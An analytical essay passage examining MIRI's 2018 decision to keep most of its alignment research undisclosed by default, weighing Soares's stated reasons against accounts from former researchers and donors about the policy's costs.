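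That was true, but the original complaint was not only about technical quality. The advisers in 2016 had generally doubted that solving the problems in Agent Foundations would be crucial for safety. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. By 2017, one enthusiastic expert had changed Open Philanthropy's view of how good the mathematics was, but not of whether it was likely to matter. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, though it now saw a more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everybody else's.

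### How much one success can show

The two rounds of review give some support to MIRI's complaint that outsiders find unfinished conceptual work hard to judge. One of the papers in the 2016 review proposed a condition called inductive coherence. The logical induction paper, which came out a few months later, shows that every logical inductor satisfies this condition and several stronger ones. The earlier paper was a step toward this result, and the reviewers' low opinion of it was a poor guide to what the same researchers would do next. The reviewers may still have been right about the earlier paper, and other unimpressive papers may not lead to better work.

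Logical induction shows that MIRI's researchers could start with a vague dissatisfaction and end with a precise theory that a respected outsider admired. That is good reason to reject the view that the institute produced only talk. But as with the historical examples, one hand-picked success is weak evidence about the success rate, and four of the five results that MIRI submitted in 2016 were attempts on the same problem.

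The problem was also a favourable one, because philosophers and mathematicians had been writing about it for more than 60 years and had left a long list of things a solution should do. "Logical Induction" could draw on probability theory, formal logic and the theory of efficient computation, and could take the idea of using a betting market to form beliefs from published work in machine learning. The paper notes that it was still unclear what would count as a satisfactory answer, so this was a real case of confusion. But anyone trying to clarify what it means to "aim" an AI system has far less to start from, so a comparable result about aiming would have been much better evidence for MIRI's strategy than another theorem about the digits of π.

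## The reasons for keeping research undisclosed by default

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Soares expected most such decisions to be based on a specific benefit to safety. MIRI researchers therefore needed a reason to publish, whereas publishing is normally the default at universities. Soares did not say who would make these decisions, nor did he set a deadline for reconsidering unreleased results.

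He described the rule more loosely a year later, in an online comment that MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) recommended. He wrote that if everyone involved in a piece of research thought it should obviously be public, it should be released without a bureaucratic process. He thought the rule would help most when a researcher felt some unease about publishing. He also warned that the incentives to publish in machine learning were so strong that many people would decide too quickly that their work was obviously safe.

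The rule did not cover all of MIRI's work. Agent Foundations stayed largely public, and individual researchers could negotiate exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Evan Hubinger announced that MIRI had agreed to let his research remain public by default. He wanted to work with the wider field and thought this required sharing his results, though he would still check each one for possible harm.

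Soares wanted to be able to decide, for each finding, whether to share it with the general public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups that took security seriously and were committed to the common good.

### How unusual the rule was

*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called the decision the most extreme reaction Axios had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. AI researchers routinely put their papers in a free online archive before peer review, so a group that kept most of its results to itself stood out.

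Other AI researchers had withheld results before MIRI did. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that few laboratories always released the code, data and trained models that others would need to copy their work easily. MIRI was unusual in withholding results for safety reasons and in doing so by default.

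The February report had raised the question of whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, and suggested that they assess the risks before publishing in areas of special concern. Google already had a similar policy of generally sharing its research, but first reviewing how people might abuse it. Under both approaches, researchers publish a result unless someone finds a problem with it.

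OpenAI had also said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research "today" but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this later. It planned to say less about how to build powerful systems, but expected sharing safety research to become more important. MIRI withheld its safety research too, because it did not believe that anyone could reliably separate it from research on building powerful systems.

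Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it seemed useful for an AI research organisation to have taken this step, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. His comment was polite and fairly non-committal, and he assumed that outsiders would be able to see the consequences.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the larger trained versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote as head of OpenAI that the worry about GPT-2 had obviously been "misplaced".

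He could say this because people had used GPT-2 for years by then. MIRI worried about concepts that might help somebody build a different and much more powerful system five or ten years later, so GPT-2's harmlessness is not much evidence about the danger of publishing those concepts. It does show that careful people can overestimate the danger of a release, and that they are more likely to discover the mistake if the release eventually happens.

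### Hurry, half-formed ideas and focus

Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision and was not trying to convince every rational person in his position to make the same one.

Soares's first reason was urgency. MIRI wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, and thought there might not be much time. Writing explanations for outsiders takes researchers' time away from new research. Soares also thought that MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner if its staff did not feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

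This reason applies to any research group with a deadline, not just one trying to clear up confusions. It is a good reason to write fewer polished papers, but a weaker one to keep rough notes private, since someone can post those in a few minutes. Justifying an intuition to a sceptic does take time, but the attempt sometimes reveals that the intuition is wrong.

Soares's point about half-formed ideas does follow from deconfusion. A biologist with half the data from an experiment can often publish something other biologists can use, but a researcher halfway to a new concept may have only a feeling that two problems are related, without settled words to explain how. Soares compared this material to Faraday's notebooks and was content to wait until somebody had distilled it. He had repeatedly met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI had done the work, and he concluded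 that such readers had not been getting much from the work anyway.

He would have minded the secrecy more if other people had worried about their own confusions as much as MIRI did about its own. Some did, and a few replied when Bensinger shared the post on LessWrong. A student who writes as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, including corrigibility, which MIRI also studied. TurnTrout thought the policy might be beneficial but said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson argued that if AGI was still far off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably students in 2018, and they could prepare by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI put material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident the material was safe. He thought formal papers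 were unnecessary because "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated".

Soares was probably right about the average machine learning researcher, but a single exceptional reader, as Maxwell was for Faraday, can make an unfinished idea worth publishing.

Soares also cited focus, though he said it would not count for much on its own. He argued that people who work alone can slowly find a new way to divide up a subject without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms. In his experience, people notice how much effort they put into imagining others' reactions only after they have spent a long time in a room where conversations stay private. He also mentioned start-up founders who found it tremendously useful to keep their companies out of sight. He encouraged MIRI's researchers to worry less about a wide audience even in the work they published.

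Ben Pace, replying on LessWrong, called this part of the case "trivially correct". He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and said those years taught him to trust his own approach to a problem instead of the consensus. Grothendieck is a good example of the value of solitude, but he went on to publish a great deal, and researchers can work in private and still share their results afterwards. Mathematicians and start-ups can benefit from focus as much as MIRI can, and those benefits support a period of privacy more than a default of permanent silence.

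### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI's more distinctive reason was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained the problem by describing two ways deconfusion might succeed. In one, which he compared to interval arithmetic, MIRI's concepts would make alignment possible without changing how anyone could build AGI.

Suppose a program has to take the square root of 4, but the 4 comes from a measurement that could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Ordinary arithmetic gives 2, with no hint that the answer is uncertain. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest and highest values the input could have, and returns the lowest and highest values the output could have:

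√[3.9, 4.1] ≈ [1.975, 2.025]

If the answer is the width in centimetres of a part that must fit a 2.01-centimetre gap, the ordinary calculation indicates that the part will fit, but the interval shows that it might not.

The square root of 3.9 is about 1.9748, so 1.975 is slightly too high to be a lower limit. To guarantee that the limits are correct, a program rounds the lower limit down, to 1.974, and the upper limit up, to 2.025. Soares had in mind errors of this kind, which arise because a computer stores most numbers only to a limited number of digits.

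The guarantee also has a price. The program must calculate two square roots instead of one, and its answers can be more cautious than they need to be. If you subtract an unknown number from itself, the answer is zero. But a simple interval program that knows only that the number lies between 3.9 and 4.1 calculates

[3.9, 4.1] − [3.9, 4.1] = [−0.2, 0.2]

because it treats the two copies as if they could differ.

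Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and interval arithmetic does not speed up these multiplications. Someone who discovered it would have found a new kind of arithmetic that is safer in an important way, without bringing AGI any closer.

Soares used probability theory as his example of the other kind of success. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. This is true even though you can't sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that sorts them while hardly thinking about probability.

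The usual way to train a picture classifier shows the connection. For each picture, the network assigns a probability to every possible label, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for a picture of a cat, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives only 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Gradient descent then changes the network to reduce the total penalty. The formula comes from statistics, and the settings with the lowest total penalty are the ones that make the correct labels most probable. A programmer can copy the formula without knowing this, but only because someone else understood it first.

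The seventeenth-century mathematicians who worked out the odds in games of chance could not have foreseen what their work would lead to. Soares feared that a good theory of how to aim an optimizer might similarly turn out to explain how to build one.

Soares said that if MIRI's insights resemble interval arithmetic, it should publish them as widely as possible. Every developer who adopts them would make safer systems, and nobody would get to AGI sooner. If the insights resemble probability theory, publishing them would help developers align their systems but might also bring more powerful systems before anyone is ready to align them. Soares said it was "much less clear" that the effect of publishing would be positive in that case, though he did not claim that it would do more harm than good.

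### Deciding without knowing which

MIRI could not tell in advance which comparison would fit a given insight. This uncertainty also follows from deconfusion, because a new concept can apply to problems its inventor has never heard of, whereas an engineer who improves a robustness score has a fair idea of what the improvement is for. MIRI could always release a result later but could not take back one it had published. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative, and that the delays might be very long, because it takes time to find out where an idea leads.

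This argument is reasonable when the possible harm is large enough. A one-in-ten chance that publication does harm outweighs a guaranteed benefit if the harm would be more than ten times as great. But the argument applies to nearly all basic research. Soares described many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and it is hard to see how anyone could prove a concept harmless, so a group that waited for proof might never publish anything interesting.

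The argument is also in tension with Soares's claim that nobody outside MIRI was using its results. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published research helps people do harm only if they can absorb and apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the idea but not to have found it themselves. By Soares's account, machine learning researchers were not in that zone for logical induction in 2018. He could answer that they might enter it later, once somebody had distilled the ideas or noticed a use for them. That would make his two claims consistent, but it would also mean that the danger lies mostly in the finished work and that half-formed notes are the least useful and least risky things to share.

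Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss deliberate misuse, and compare AI research with the discovery of security flaws in software. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because the maker can write a patch in a few weeks and send it to users automatically. They warn AI researchers not to assume that publication would also help defenders more than attackers in AI, where there may be no easy fix.

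Selective disclosure is even harder for MIRI than for someone who finds a software flaw. The people who would fix a flaw are usually not the people who would exploit it, so the finder can tell the fixers first. MIRI was worried about developers who mean no harm but build something they cannot control. A company that might use a new theory of optimization to align its system might also use it to finish the system sooner. MIRI could restrict its results to groups it trusted, as Soares suggested, but it would have to trust them to use the results for alignment and not to speed up development.

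Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They had in mind scientists who excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but the question is just as uncomfortable for a group that withholds its research. MIRI's rule works best when other people don't follow it. If every alignment group had kept its early concepts private, MIRI would have had much less to read. Logical induction, for example, drew on other people's published work.

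### What happened in closed rooms

Soares's remaining reason was that many people at MIRI flinched away from having insights if they hadn't first worked out how those insights might affect capabilities. Working this out took effort, so they often hadn't done it. Anyone who set out to do public research therefore searched only among ideas that were clearly safe to share, and Soares thought the ideas they avoided might well include most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for.

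MIRI had tried removing the pressure by holding "closed" retreats and setting aside closed rooms, where everyone knew that an idea could get out only if all of them backed its release and went through a slow, annoying approval procedure. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming "extend[ed] further and wider". Soares thought it had helped to postpone worries about an idea until someone wanted to publish it, instead of facing them before mentioning it to a colleague, even when the worries later looked paranoid or silly.

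He called this an empirical observation and offered no others in support of the rule. He did not say how many retreats there were, how many people attended or how many noticed no difference, and he did not describe any comparison with similar open sessions. People at a retreat could also feel freer because they have fewer interruptions, spend all day with colleagues they like, or know that the organisers hope secrecy will help. The reports concern only the range of the conversation, not whether the ideas were better.

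MIRI could have tested the effect fairly easily by randomly choosing which brainstorming sessions to close and later asking a researcher who did not know which sessions were closed to judge the ideas. With so few people, the result would have been rough, but much better evidence than participants' reports of how they felt.

The inhibition is plausible. In a reply to Bensinger's post, David Manheim said the description resonated with him because biosecurity has a similar problem, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks in case they give somebody the idea. But the difficulty Manheim described was having to keep what you think about separate from what you discuss, and researchers still had to do this under MIRI's rule. They could speak freely to each other, but had to be careful with every friend, visitor and former colleague who worked on the same problems.

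MIRI had also helped to create the inhibition. Soares said that it tried to encourage a conservative attitude to security among its staff, and people trained to see danger in their ideas will naturally hesitate to have them. Keeping research undisclosed helps researchers who fear capabilities insights, whether or not the fear is justified, but a group without that fear would gain little from it.

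Even if the reports are accurate, they support something weaker than nondisclosure by default. The researchers felt freer because they could put off the decision about publishing. MIRI could have given them the same freedom by keeping every result private for a year and then releasing it unless somebody objected. Soares's 2019 comment suggests he would reply that a researcher who expects to publish next year is still under some pressure and, when the date arrives, is likely to convince himself that the idea is safe. Soares wanted people to feel socially comfortable deciding against publication. Nondisclosure by default does more for this than a delay, though how much more is unknown because nobody reported trying a delay.

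### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares gave a frank list of the rule's costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- It would do less to speed up the progress of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- It would find it harder to raise money, since donors would have less work to look at.
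- It would have to spend effort on keeping things private, and would pay a social price for it.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to make up for the loss in recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the rest "in full". He also regretted that it would be harder to collaborate with the few outsiders pursuing deconfusion, and invited them to get in touch or join the staff.

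These drawbacks were also why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. Before 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers together to discuss safety, MIRI had thought it was especially well placed to do outreach. By 2018 other people were doing it. Money was also less of a constraint after a recent increase in donations, which was partly why MIRI could show donors less of its work.

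The loss of feedback seems the most serious drawback for deconfusion. Programmers can often see when their code fails, but someone who has adopted a muddled concept may need an outsider to point it out, and colleagues in the same closed group are likely to have picked up the same muddle. John Maxwell made a related point on LessWrong. He cited a description of how NASA has three teams write the same software independently and lets the three programs vote, because they are unlikely to all have a bug in the same place. He thought that several independent safety teams might similarly protect the field against a fatal flaw that one team had missed.

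On this view, some of the duplicated work that TurnTrout dreaded would be useful. A student who independently reaches MIRI's conclusion has checked it, and one who reaches a different conclusion may have found a mistake. But NASA's system can overrule a faulty program only because it receives the answers from all three. If MIRI never released its conclusion, nobody could compare it with the student's.

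Whittlestone and Ovadya add a drawback that Soares did not list. Publishing less can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups, which may also use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. This was less of a concern for MIRI than for a company, because MIRI had no product to protect. Still, it proposed to judge for itself which groups were responsible enough to see its findings. Soares described no procedures for making such decisions, whereas Whittlestone and Ovadya recommended established ones so that outsiders would have some reason to accept the decisions.

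MIRI might have lost less feedback and funding, without publishing anything, by showing results to a few outsiders in confidence, as it had once done with logical induction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on the same idea. It proposes four levels of disclosure, intended to let researchers show the evidence for a claim without revealing material that would help people misuse AI. The requirements are lightest for exploratory work and heaviest for claims that will guide decisions about deployment or governance. Much of MIRI's research in 2018 would have counted as exploratory. Its claim that the research deserved several million dollars a year would not have, and a few outside readers bound to secrecy could have examined that claim.

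### If AGI is already close

Soares admitted that the worry about advancing capabilities depends on timelines. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's concepts would have had little chance to influence how anyone built it, and most of their value would have come from applying them directly to neural networks. He did not rely on this argument, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

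The reasons for the rule are strongest in different circumstances. The need to hurry matters most if AGI is a few years away. The danger that a concept will slowly grow into a new way of building AI matters most if AGI is decades away, as do the very long delays Soares thought might be necessary. MIRI did not know which situation it was in, so it was sensible to consider both. But the rule works less well if AGI is near, because developers would then need any concept that could help them align their systems as soon as possible, and a long delay could make the concept worthless.

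By 2026 the leading companies were acting as though AGI might be near. In April, Altman wrote of a possible future in which a few companies control "superintelligence", and of OpenAI's push to build data centres around the world. He gave no date for AGI, and the head of a company that sells AI has reasons to make it sound close. But if AGI is close, then by Soares's reasoning the worry about advancing capabilities is now a much weaker argument for withholding research like the 2017 programme, because a new foundation for optimization that began far behind gradient descent would have very little time to catch up and change how anyone builds AGI.

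The same reasoning is less reassuring for discoveries that apply to existing networks. Soares was thinking of concepts whose uses might not become clear for five or ten years. If an alignment researcher works out why a training method produces more capable models, a company that already has data centres running could use the answer in its next model. Short timelines make publishing that insight more worrying, because there is less time to prepare for the result. They also make it more urgent to share what the researcher has learned about controlling the model, which may be in the same paper.

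## What researchers and donors reported about the policy

In 2018 Soares could only predict the drawbacks of nondisclosure for MIRI. Since then, a few people who worked there have described its confidentiality rules, and a few donors and readers have explained how the secrecy affected their view of the institute. Nearly all of them wrote on LessWrong or the EA Forum, and their accounts cover different projects over about eight years.

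### Secrecy before the announcement

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and her work included logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that MIRI "became very secretive about research" once its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them.

According to Taylor, MIRI also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because even a refusal to answer could reveal that someone had a secret project. Researchers were instead to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar work in touch.

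This arrangement hides secret projects well, but it depends on one person to notice every connection. That is hard in deconfusion, where two researchers can be stuck on the same difficulty but describe it so differently that they would only recognize it as the same after a long conversation with each other.

Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question openly would bring AI sooner. Soares's 2018 rule covered research results, so the pressure she describes went further than the rule.

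She left the year before the announcement, so she cannot say how the 2018 rule worked in practice. Her account does suggest that MIRI was already secretive before the announcement, which fits its own statement in April 2017 that it would keep its new work private for a while. Ben Pace recalled that MIRI had earlier spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. A long-standing donor who writes as Larks knew of at least one result that MIRI had withheld for similar reasons in 2010, and he wondered whether MIRI had since forgotten it.

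Taylor wrote four years after leaving MIRI, which she had come to distrust, and people there disputed parts of her story. Some of their replies appear under a second post of hers on LessWrong. One critical reply is evidently by Soares, because its author writes as her old employer and another commenter calls its vocabulary "Nate-dialect". He thought many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and said he had felt a communication barrier between them since the end of her time at MIRI. He answered only the passages that cited him personally, so he did not address her description of the rule against asking colleagues, which names no one. Taylor replied that nobody's memory is perfect after several years, and that she could report only what people had said and the most reasonable reading of it.

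Another critic complained that Taylor's summary presented layers of interpretation as observed facts. This critic had a non-technical job at MIRI, had not worked there at the same time as Taylor and was not speaking for the institute.

These exchanges are a good reason to be careful with her reports of what other people meant, but they cast less doubt on her memory of a plain instruction that she says other researchers also received. In the same thread, she wrote that she did not believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, though she acknowledged that disillusionment might have influenced her view. That opinion is weaker evidence because she left before MIRI did most of the private research.

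### Thomas Kwa and the information bubble

In a more detailed and more recent account, Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that he worked with MIRI full-time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September 2023. The team started with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Soares mentored them loosely, talking to them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

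Kwa described the confidentiality rule as a single "info bubble" around the project. Team members needed Soares's approval to share the ideas he told them outside the bubble, but could share their own at their discretion. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because he considered it close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares saw some benefit in telling them more, but thought good researchers would manage without the extra detail and the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

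The rule is much harder to apply to a way of thinking than to a finished result with one author. Suppose Soares suggests an unusual way of looking at an agent, a team member uses the suggestion to build a small model, and a colleague finds a flaw in the model. Nobody would have found the flaw without Soares's suggestion. Kwa said that before anyone could mention it to outsiders, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it touched on and where those ideas had come from. The team existed to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly everything it produced drew on earlier ideas in this way. Kwa thought this "really disincentivized" the team from sharing anything, even ideas that the rule would have allowed them to share.

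He came to think they had been too cautious. He argued that a stuck team probably has no very dangerous secrets and has more to gain from advice. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked in public until its results became impressive, then gone private. This is roughly the reverse of MIRI's rule. Soares would presumably object that by the time an idea looks impressive, the notes that led to it are already public.

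Shortly before the dialogue, the team talked to another alignment researcher, who pointed out so many problems with their research and their account of how it would help that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Someone who knew the field could point this out after hearing roughly what the team was trying to do, without access to any secret result.

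### How likely a leak was

The team had feared that discussing its work with other alignment researchers could speed up the development of more powerful AI systems at OpenAI. Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking might be useful for building AI as well as for aligning it, and it might spread among those researchers and reach OpenAI. A reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe. Kwa replied with separate rough numbers for a careful team and for one that talks to lots of people but does not publish.

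He put the chance that the ideas were useful at 15%. If they were useful, he gave them a 15% chance of spreading from a careful team and a 50% chance of spreading from a talkative one. Multiplying the two chances gives

0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, or about 2%

0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075, or about 8%

Earlier in the project he had been more confident in some of the methods and would have put the first chance at 45%.

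| Chance that the ideas were useful | Chance of a leak, careful team | Chance of a leak, talkative team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (his view in 2023) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |
| 45% (his earlier view) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |

The difference matters most for the choice of policy, because secrecy lowers the risk of a leak without removing it. By Kwa's later numbers, talking freely raises that risk by about five percentage points. If a leak would do as much harm as a success would do good, outside advice would have to raise the team's chance of success by more than five points to be worth the risk. That is a large increase for inexperienced researchers attempting a very hard problem, and Kwa explained that the team had worried about this situation. His estimate therefore supports the caution more than his complaint suggests.

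The calculation is crude, though. A leaked idea might help a company only slightly. Good advice can also be valuable if it persuades people to abandon a project. According to Kwa, earlier criticism would have freed him to do something else, and the estimate does not count that benefit.

### To whom the team owed its silence

Soares replied that Kwa had misunderstood the agreement. Soares said he had made it with Hebbar, and that the other members owed their confidentiality to Hebbar and his best judgement, "not to me". He said he had tried to tell the whole team this on various occasions but had perhaps not got it across. He also said he might have ideas that would speed up AI development, but he was far from confident that any particular one would, and pointed out that most ideas don't work.

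Kwa had earlier said that secrecy about Soares's ideas was a condition of working with him. He later said that Soares had demanded it in only a couple of cases, and that in practice the team had preferred to ask Soares because his view of what was dangerous differed from theirs.

If Soares is right, at least one researcher spent up to a year following a stricter rule than his mentor had intended. This mistake is easy to make when the agreement is informal and disclosing the wrong thing could be disastrous, because someone who is unsure whether he may speak will usually keep quiet. Even in the published dialogue, Kwa was vague about the team's research methods because he did not know how much Soares would want him to reveal.

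Kwa's teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, after the least productive months, thought the confidentiality requirements were "basically reasonable". He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought communication problems had slowed the work by about half, but he meant misunderstandings between Soares and the team in general. Barnett's view of the project fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. He thought the team had lost months to work that Soares did not consider promising, but had also gained an understanding of the alignment problem that nobody could really get from MIRI's public writing alone.

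The effect of secrecy is difficult to separate from the project's other problems. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, the long gaps between meetings and Soares's manner. Soares said he had been reluctant to give the project much of his time and had agreed to occasional mentoring only because Hebbar asked. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed with full access to Soares's thinking, but was not sure that it would have.

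In the same dialogue, Bird Concept compared MIRI with the Manhattan Project, where managers split up the work so that nobody could piece together the whole plan, and scientists objected that they could not think clearly about one part in isolation. Bird Concept and Kwa both said they had heard similar complaints from former MIRI employees. Neither said who these employees were or when they had worked there, so it is unclear whether the complaints concern the 2017 programme. Kwa thought his own case was different because his team had not been given a piece of a larger plan. They had to find a useful part of the problem themselves, without knowing what Soares already thought about it.

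### Researchers who kept their work public

The rule made little difference for some people. Evan Hubinger announced in 2019 that he was joining MIRI on the understanding that his research would be public by default. His announcement is good evidence that a researcher could negotiate an exception, but he wrote it as he started the job, too early to say how well the arrangement would work. When Larks criticised MIRI's secrecy at the end of that year, one MIRI researcher replied, "My work at MIRI is public, btw."

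Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, said that the policy had no direct effect on her. She had always used her own judgement and published the vast majority of her work. She did not pursue research that she expected to increase the risk from AI. Avoiding such research makes secrecy mostly unnecessary, but it is close to the habit that Soares wanted to break, of considering only ideas that are clearly safe to share. Kosoy has shown that a person can do plenty of good public work this way, but it is unknown what she might have found otherwise.

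Soares also described the rule as flexible in his 2019 comment, writing that it existed "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". It seems to have been that flexible for Hubinger, who knew what he wanted and settled the terms beforehand. Kwa was newer to research and depended on a mentor whose judgement about danger he trusted more than his own. A rule that leaves a lot to discretion is likely to restrict people like Kwa more than it does confident researchers, whatever its author intends.

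### What readers expected

Readers on LessWrong had raised some of these problems soon after the announcement. TurnTrout worried about duplicating MIRI's work in a dissertation, and Donald Hobson thought that withholding the research would leave future recruits less prepared. Kwa's team had to spend much of its time working out what Soares believed, which gives Hobson's point some support. Kwa advised anyone in a similar position to start with a better understanding of Soares's worldview.

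Pace, who supported the policy for making research progress, called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building the field. Another reader, undecided between MIRI and Paul Christiano, asked whether it made sense to support both, keeping fundamental insights into intelligence private while sharing work on aligning systems like the existing ones. Supporting both makes sense if researchers can tell which kind of work they are doing, and MIRI's exception for Hubinger was a step in that direction.

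### Why Larks stopped donating

Larks published an annual review of AI safety organisations for donors, in which he compared each group's research output with its budget. He was sympathetic to MIRI, where he had been a summer fellow and had friends on the staff, and he had donated to it consistently for many years.

In his 2018 review he found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". He did not want researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for the sake of funding, and he accepted that MIRI's work might need secrecy. If so, somebody had to do that work, and he knew of no one clearly better suited. But he thought a donor also had to consider other reasons for an organisation to publish nothing. Its research might have failed, its staff might enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or they might be doing something they don't want people to discover. An outsider can't tell these possibilities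 apart. In 2019 he added that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams working for years on something pointless.

Larks considered three solutions. Donors could rely on the researchers' character, but only if the researchers had exceptional integrity and the donors understood their moral code. Larks did not think this was true of MIRI or of many other organisations. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing the dangerous ideas, which could protect donors from fraud but not from an honest team doing misguided research. The most practical suggestion was for a few major donors to read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks wrote that if MIRI was already doing this, it had kept it secret from him.

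He printed his decision in a simple substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He wrote that he had given to MIRI in the past because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not "in good faith" do so that year. His main reason was its lack of disclosure, though he also noted its large budget and reserves. He gave to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead. A year later he reached the same decision about MIRI in almost the same words.

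Larks's 2019 review also contains some evidence that secrecy limited the feedback MIRI received. Two academic philosophers had criticised a theory of rational decision developed at MIRI. Larks thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they argued against. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers. That is a good answer to the charge that academics ignored MIRI, but it doesn't address the work MIRI kept private.

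### The replies to Larks

Pace still endorsed donating to MIRI. He had never relied on outside experts to check its research, because he thought academia was slow and confused about the problem. He trusted how MIRI's leaders reasoned about AI, and the "Embedded Agency" series had persuaded him that the technical work made sense. He doubted that secrecy had removed much scrutiny. When MIRI published freely, Christiano, Wei Dai and a few others had engaged with the research, but they mostly said they did not see why it would work. Pace did not expect them ever to prove that it wouldn't.

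He also rejected the suggestion that MIRI might be using secrecy to hide a lack of results. MIRI had hesitated for months over logical induction, when it certainly had a result, so its caution in 2018 was consistent with its past behavior. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't address Larks's worry that a sincere team could be mistaken about its progress.

Pace joked that Larks had complained in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research and in the next that it was hiding its best research. The complaints are compatible, because a donor who cannot tell which is true has to allow for both, and either would be bad for the field.

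Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's work and increased its support because of the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, but said Open Philanthropy's support had not been a major factor for him. The example counts against his claim that publication had brought little extra scrutiny, since MIRI's largest institutional critic had changed its mind because of a finished paper. Pace also thought MIRI should write up at least a few clear results over the following years. He said that without its annual reports, including the admission that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, he would have had to plan as though much of MIRI did not exist.

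Kosoy granted that it was fair to judge an organisation only by what it published, but thought it wrong to disqualify one for keeping some work secret. She compared secret research to management overhead, which uses up part of a donation without directly producing anything the donor wants. A charity with high overheads can still be the best choice if it achieves enough with the rest of the money. A donor could therefore count MIRI's secret work as worth nothing, divide the value of its public work by its whole budget, and compare the result with the same figure for other groups.

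This test is sensible, and it avoids having to guess about unpublished work. It was hard for MIRI to pass in 2018, when Larks found that it had published essentially nothing, with a few exceptions. In 2019 he credited MIRI with an excellent paper by Hubinger and others on trained systems that carry out their own searches, but MIRI's budget had also grown.

### What MIRI told donors in 2025

Questions about what donors could see continued after the research that first raised them had ended. In late 2025, a reader on the EA Forum asked MIRI for a concrete list of its outputs and budget over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested that MIRI could still give the hours worked, the general type of project, whether it was still active, and any identifiable effects. These details could give donors a good deal of information without revealing the ideas.

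A MIRI employee replied that the reader was giving too much weight to the fear of speeding up AI. The employee said that MIRI had closed its research years before because of that fear, but had a different reason for not publishing complete lists. It mainly wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one or defend it afterwards. It did publish some lists and budget figures in some years. The employee said that donors who want to buy a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less money.

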